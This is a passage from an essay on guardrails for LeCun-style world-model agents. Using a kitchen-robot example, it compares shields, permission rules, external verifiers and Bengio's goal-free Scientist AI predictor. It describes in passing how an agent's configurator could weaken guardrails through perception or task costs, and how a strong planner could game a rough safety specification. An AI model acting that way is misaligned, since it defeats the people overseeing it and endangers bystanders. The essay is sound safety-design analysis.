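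None of this shielding uses u, v or the deadline, so the configurator in LeCun's agent couldn't weaken it by changing costs. The configurator might still weaken it through perception, because the shield uses the same encoder as the planner and LeCun lets the configurator tune perception to the task. A separate encoder, like the one that did best when Mootz and colleagues tested safety checks in their maze, would give the configurator the least influence over the shield, because it wouldn't depend on the modules the configurator adjusts. This design would require a second perception system, more labelled data and more computation at every step.

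Filters can also have user-controlled settings, and Cao and Bansal describe the threshold on V as user-defined. *AnySafe* (2025) also lets a user specify the hazard with a picture. During training, any image from the world model's data can represent what to avoid, and a calibrated similarity score determines how similar a situation can be to that image before it counts as unsafe. A parent could show the robot a photo of a child's hand on the chopping board. This partly solves the problem of hazards the designer didn't foresee. But if a later picture replaces the earlier one, anyone who can show the robot a picture can also remove the parent's guardrail.

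### Who may change what

Permission rules deal with the parent's problem by tying each change to a person. Computer systems have worked this way for decades, although nobody appears to have published a version for a world-model planner. One scheme for the kitchen robot might be:

| Request | Who may make it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone in the room | Takes effect at once |
| New task or deadline | The user | The configurator adjusts the task cost, up to the cap |
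| Stricter guardrail | The user or a parent | Lasts until someone with permission to loosen it does so |
| Looser guardrail | Named adults who identify themselves | Ends after a set time |
| New guardrail function | The designer | Arrives as a signed update after testing |

The scheme treats loosening and tightening differently because mistakes in the two directions have different consequences. A guest who makes the robot too careful only delays dinner. The time limit on loosening helps with the dilemma between adjustable and fixed guardrails, since an adult could relax the rules for ten seconds to deal with a burning pan without leaving them relaxed overnight. However, she would have to identify herself quickly enough to deal with the fire.

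These rules only work together with one of the other designs. The user who calls out that dinner is urgent is making a permitted request, but in LeCun's sum that request can outweigh a guardrail the user has no permission to change. So the rules have to cover how a change affects the guardrails, as well as which setting it changes. A hard constraint does this automatically, but if the guardrails are weighted, the code that enforces the minimum ratio has to check every change to the task cost, whoever requests it.

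For the same reason, a record of changes should include the deadline and the resulting ratio as well as v and the request behind it. Even a complete record would not show influence that comes through training, such as from customer ratings. The gate would still keep each proposed weight within the permitted range, which is a good reason to keep the gate out of the training.

Builders can make the permission gate very reliable because it is short and its job is easy to state. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends turning parts of what a network has learned into formally verified code, and illustrates the limits of this approach with an example. A physicist could usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one they use to recognise their own mother. The gate can be written down like the rocket algorithm, but recognising the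 toddler or a named adult's voice is like recognising one's mother, and an impostor would attack that recognition step.

### A verifier outside the agent

The most ambitious design treats the entire agent, configurator included, as untrusted. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components around the agent. A world model describes what the agent's actions would do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier has to show that an output meets the specification before it can affect anything. This check doesn't depend on how the agent came up with the action. If the configurator has set u to zero, the planner may well propose cutting beside the child, but the verifier rejects the proposal.

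One of the paper's examples is a household robot, whose specification includes moving safely around people and whose world model covers different home layouts. For self-driving cars, the paper suggests a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others, plus a smaller core of rules for a backup system to maintain when the car meets a situation outside its model. The backup is needed because switching off the controller isn't always safe, for example when a car is on a motorway. The same is true of the robot with the hot oil.

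The paper calls for specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by searching further. LeCun's cost functions usually lack this property, because a planner can nearly always reduce their sum a little further.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the proof holds in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator, which is what LeCun's agent would have, is at level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a proof gives weaker assurance for a longer plan, by the same arithmetic that LeCun uses against language models. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe by the verifier has at least a 99% chance of being safe in reality over ten steps,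 but that bound falls to 37% over 1,000. They therefore suggest approving an agent for a limited period and moving it to a safe mode if it can't pass again when the period ends.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. The paper answers that the models should include their own uncertainty, and that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. The second answer is clever when the danger is a scheming superintelligence, but it doesn't help much with a toddler, who is dangerous to plan around because nobody can predict her. For people, the paper suggests a model that lists everything they might do and requires the plan to be safe in each case. This is sound in principle, but it would again leave a robot unable to move in a small kitchen.

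The other difficulty is writing the specification. "Harm" is harder to define formally than a rule about knives and distances, and the paper warns that a rough substitute can fail once a strong planner searches for plans that satisfy it. This is close to Byrnes's argument that a locked guardrail may still be wrong. The paper also says that collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk, and that outsiders can inspect and challenge an explicit specification. This would at least make some of the designer's power over the guardrails visible to the public.

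Progress since 2024 has mostly come in limited settings. The planner by Nath and colleagues and the parking shield both give probabilities backed by a proof, but the proofs depend on held-out data resembling what the robot will meet, and neither uses an audited model. Mootz and colleagues also point out that a certificate about a world model's internal state doesn't automatically certify the real system. In 2025 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed guaranteed safety by design among its research areas and said that sound abstractions of physical laws were still hard to construct.

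The verifier would also need its own world model. If it used the agent's, the configurator could influence the evidence the verifier relied on.

### Bengio's alternative

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, prefers to start from a system without goals. His organisation, LawZero, is developing one that predicts and explains, which he calls Scientist AI. In January he told Fortune (2026) that this work had made him "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals.

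In an overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. A system can have more or less of each. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a Predictor whose training data distinguish between a fact and a record of someone claiming it. A sentence in which a person expresses a goal is therefore evidence about that person, not something for the model to imitate. The Predictor learns to estimate how probable statements are, given those data, and its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses a prediction. Training a configurator on task success, which could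 teach it to neglect a guardrail, would break this rule.

Ordinary code around the Predictor supplies any agency the system needs, and the Predictor also serves as the guardrail on that code. It estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system acts and if it doesn't, and compares the two as log-odds. For example, if the risk of a cut finger is 0.1% when a robot waits and 1% when it chops, the log-odds differ by about 2.3, so with a threshold of 2 the robot would not chop.

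The safety argument is that dangerous Predictors would be rare. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors do that, and nothing in the training pushes towards them. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of getting one, given assumptions about the training. Their argument excludes misuse and errors caused by too little data or computation. Those exclusions are reasonable for an argument about hidden goals, but they mean it doesn't cover errors such as a kitchen robot overlooking a toddler.

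LeCun rejected the idea in February 2026, after Bengio presented it at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces his response. He disagreed with "the whole premise" because he didn't think a system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wrote that AI should have goals, and that by construction it "must" fulfil them and "must abide by the safety guardrail constraints."

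Bengio has since addressed the question of usefulness in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. He accepted that he could have explained the idea better. He had talked mostly about predictors without goals, while the world is demanding and building agents. In the short term, he said, such a predictor could improve the guardrails around existing agents that nobody fully trusts, because blocking a bad action only requires predicting the harm it would cause. Later, the same mathematics could help train an agent with guarantees of its own.

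That brings Bengio much closer to LeCun than LeCun's description of his own recommendation as the "opposite" would suggest. Both want a system that acts, and both blame part of the danger on models that imitate people. They differ over where to put the goals, which LeCun places in a cost module that steers the whole agent and Bengio places in code around a component that is not designed to pursue any outcome.

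Critics doubt that the boundary would hold. A reader of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a LessWrong post about the original 2025 proposal, observed that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its ratings as moves. This supports LeCun, since an objective has to enter somewhere before anything useful happens. Bengio's 2026 paper largely concedes the reader's point, saying that its guarantees don't stop anyone from making the Predictor part of an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might answer with steps that include building an agent to do it. The guardrail in the 2026 paper covers this case at least in part, because it treats giving an answer as an action that could cause harm.

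### What LeCun's "must" requires

LeCun's two uses of "must" can conflict. The kitchen robot must make dinner and must not cut beside the child, and while she stands there it can't do both. If the guardrail always takes priority, "must fulfil" means "must fulfil when it can do so safely". This is a priority order or a hard constraint, which the weighted sum in his 2022 paper doesn't provide. A minimum ratio provides it only if the builder also caps everything else in the sum and ensures that even slightly unsafe plans incur more than a negligible penalty. LeCun's February post uses the word "constraints", so he may have had something stronger than a weighted sum in mind.

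Guaranteeing "by construction" that a robot obeys its guardrails takes more than a constraint in the planner, because a robot in reactive mode acts without the planner. The actions themselves must also be checked. The configurator must also be unable to alter the constraint's limit or the perception it depends on. LeCun describes the configurator as setting the parameters of all the other modules, so he would have to remove some of its powers. If anyone can adjust a guardrail after the robot leaves the factory, the design also needs rules about who has permission to do so. If nobody can, the robot has to obey its guardrails even without such rules, whether the guardrails are good or bad.

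LeCun's "must" doesn't strictly require a verifier with a proof, as long as it refers to what the agent predicts. A kitchen robot's planner can satisfy a constraint perfectly in its own forecast, and the robot can still cut someone who wasn't in the forecast. If LeCun means that the robot must be safe in the actual kitchen, he needs an independent estimate of what its actions will do. Bengio's Predictor is one candidate for providing that estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* already listed double-checking an agent's proposed actions among the main uses of a Scientist AI.
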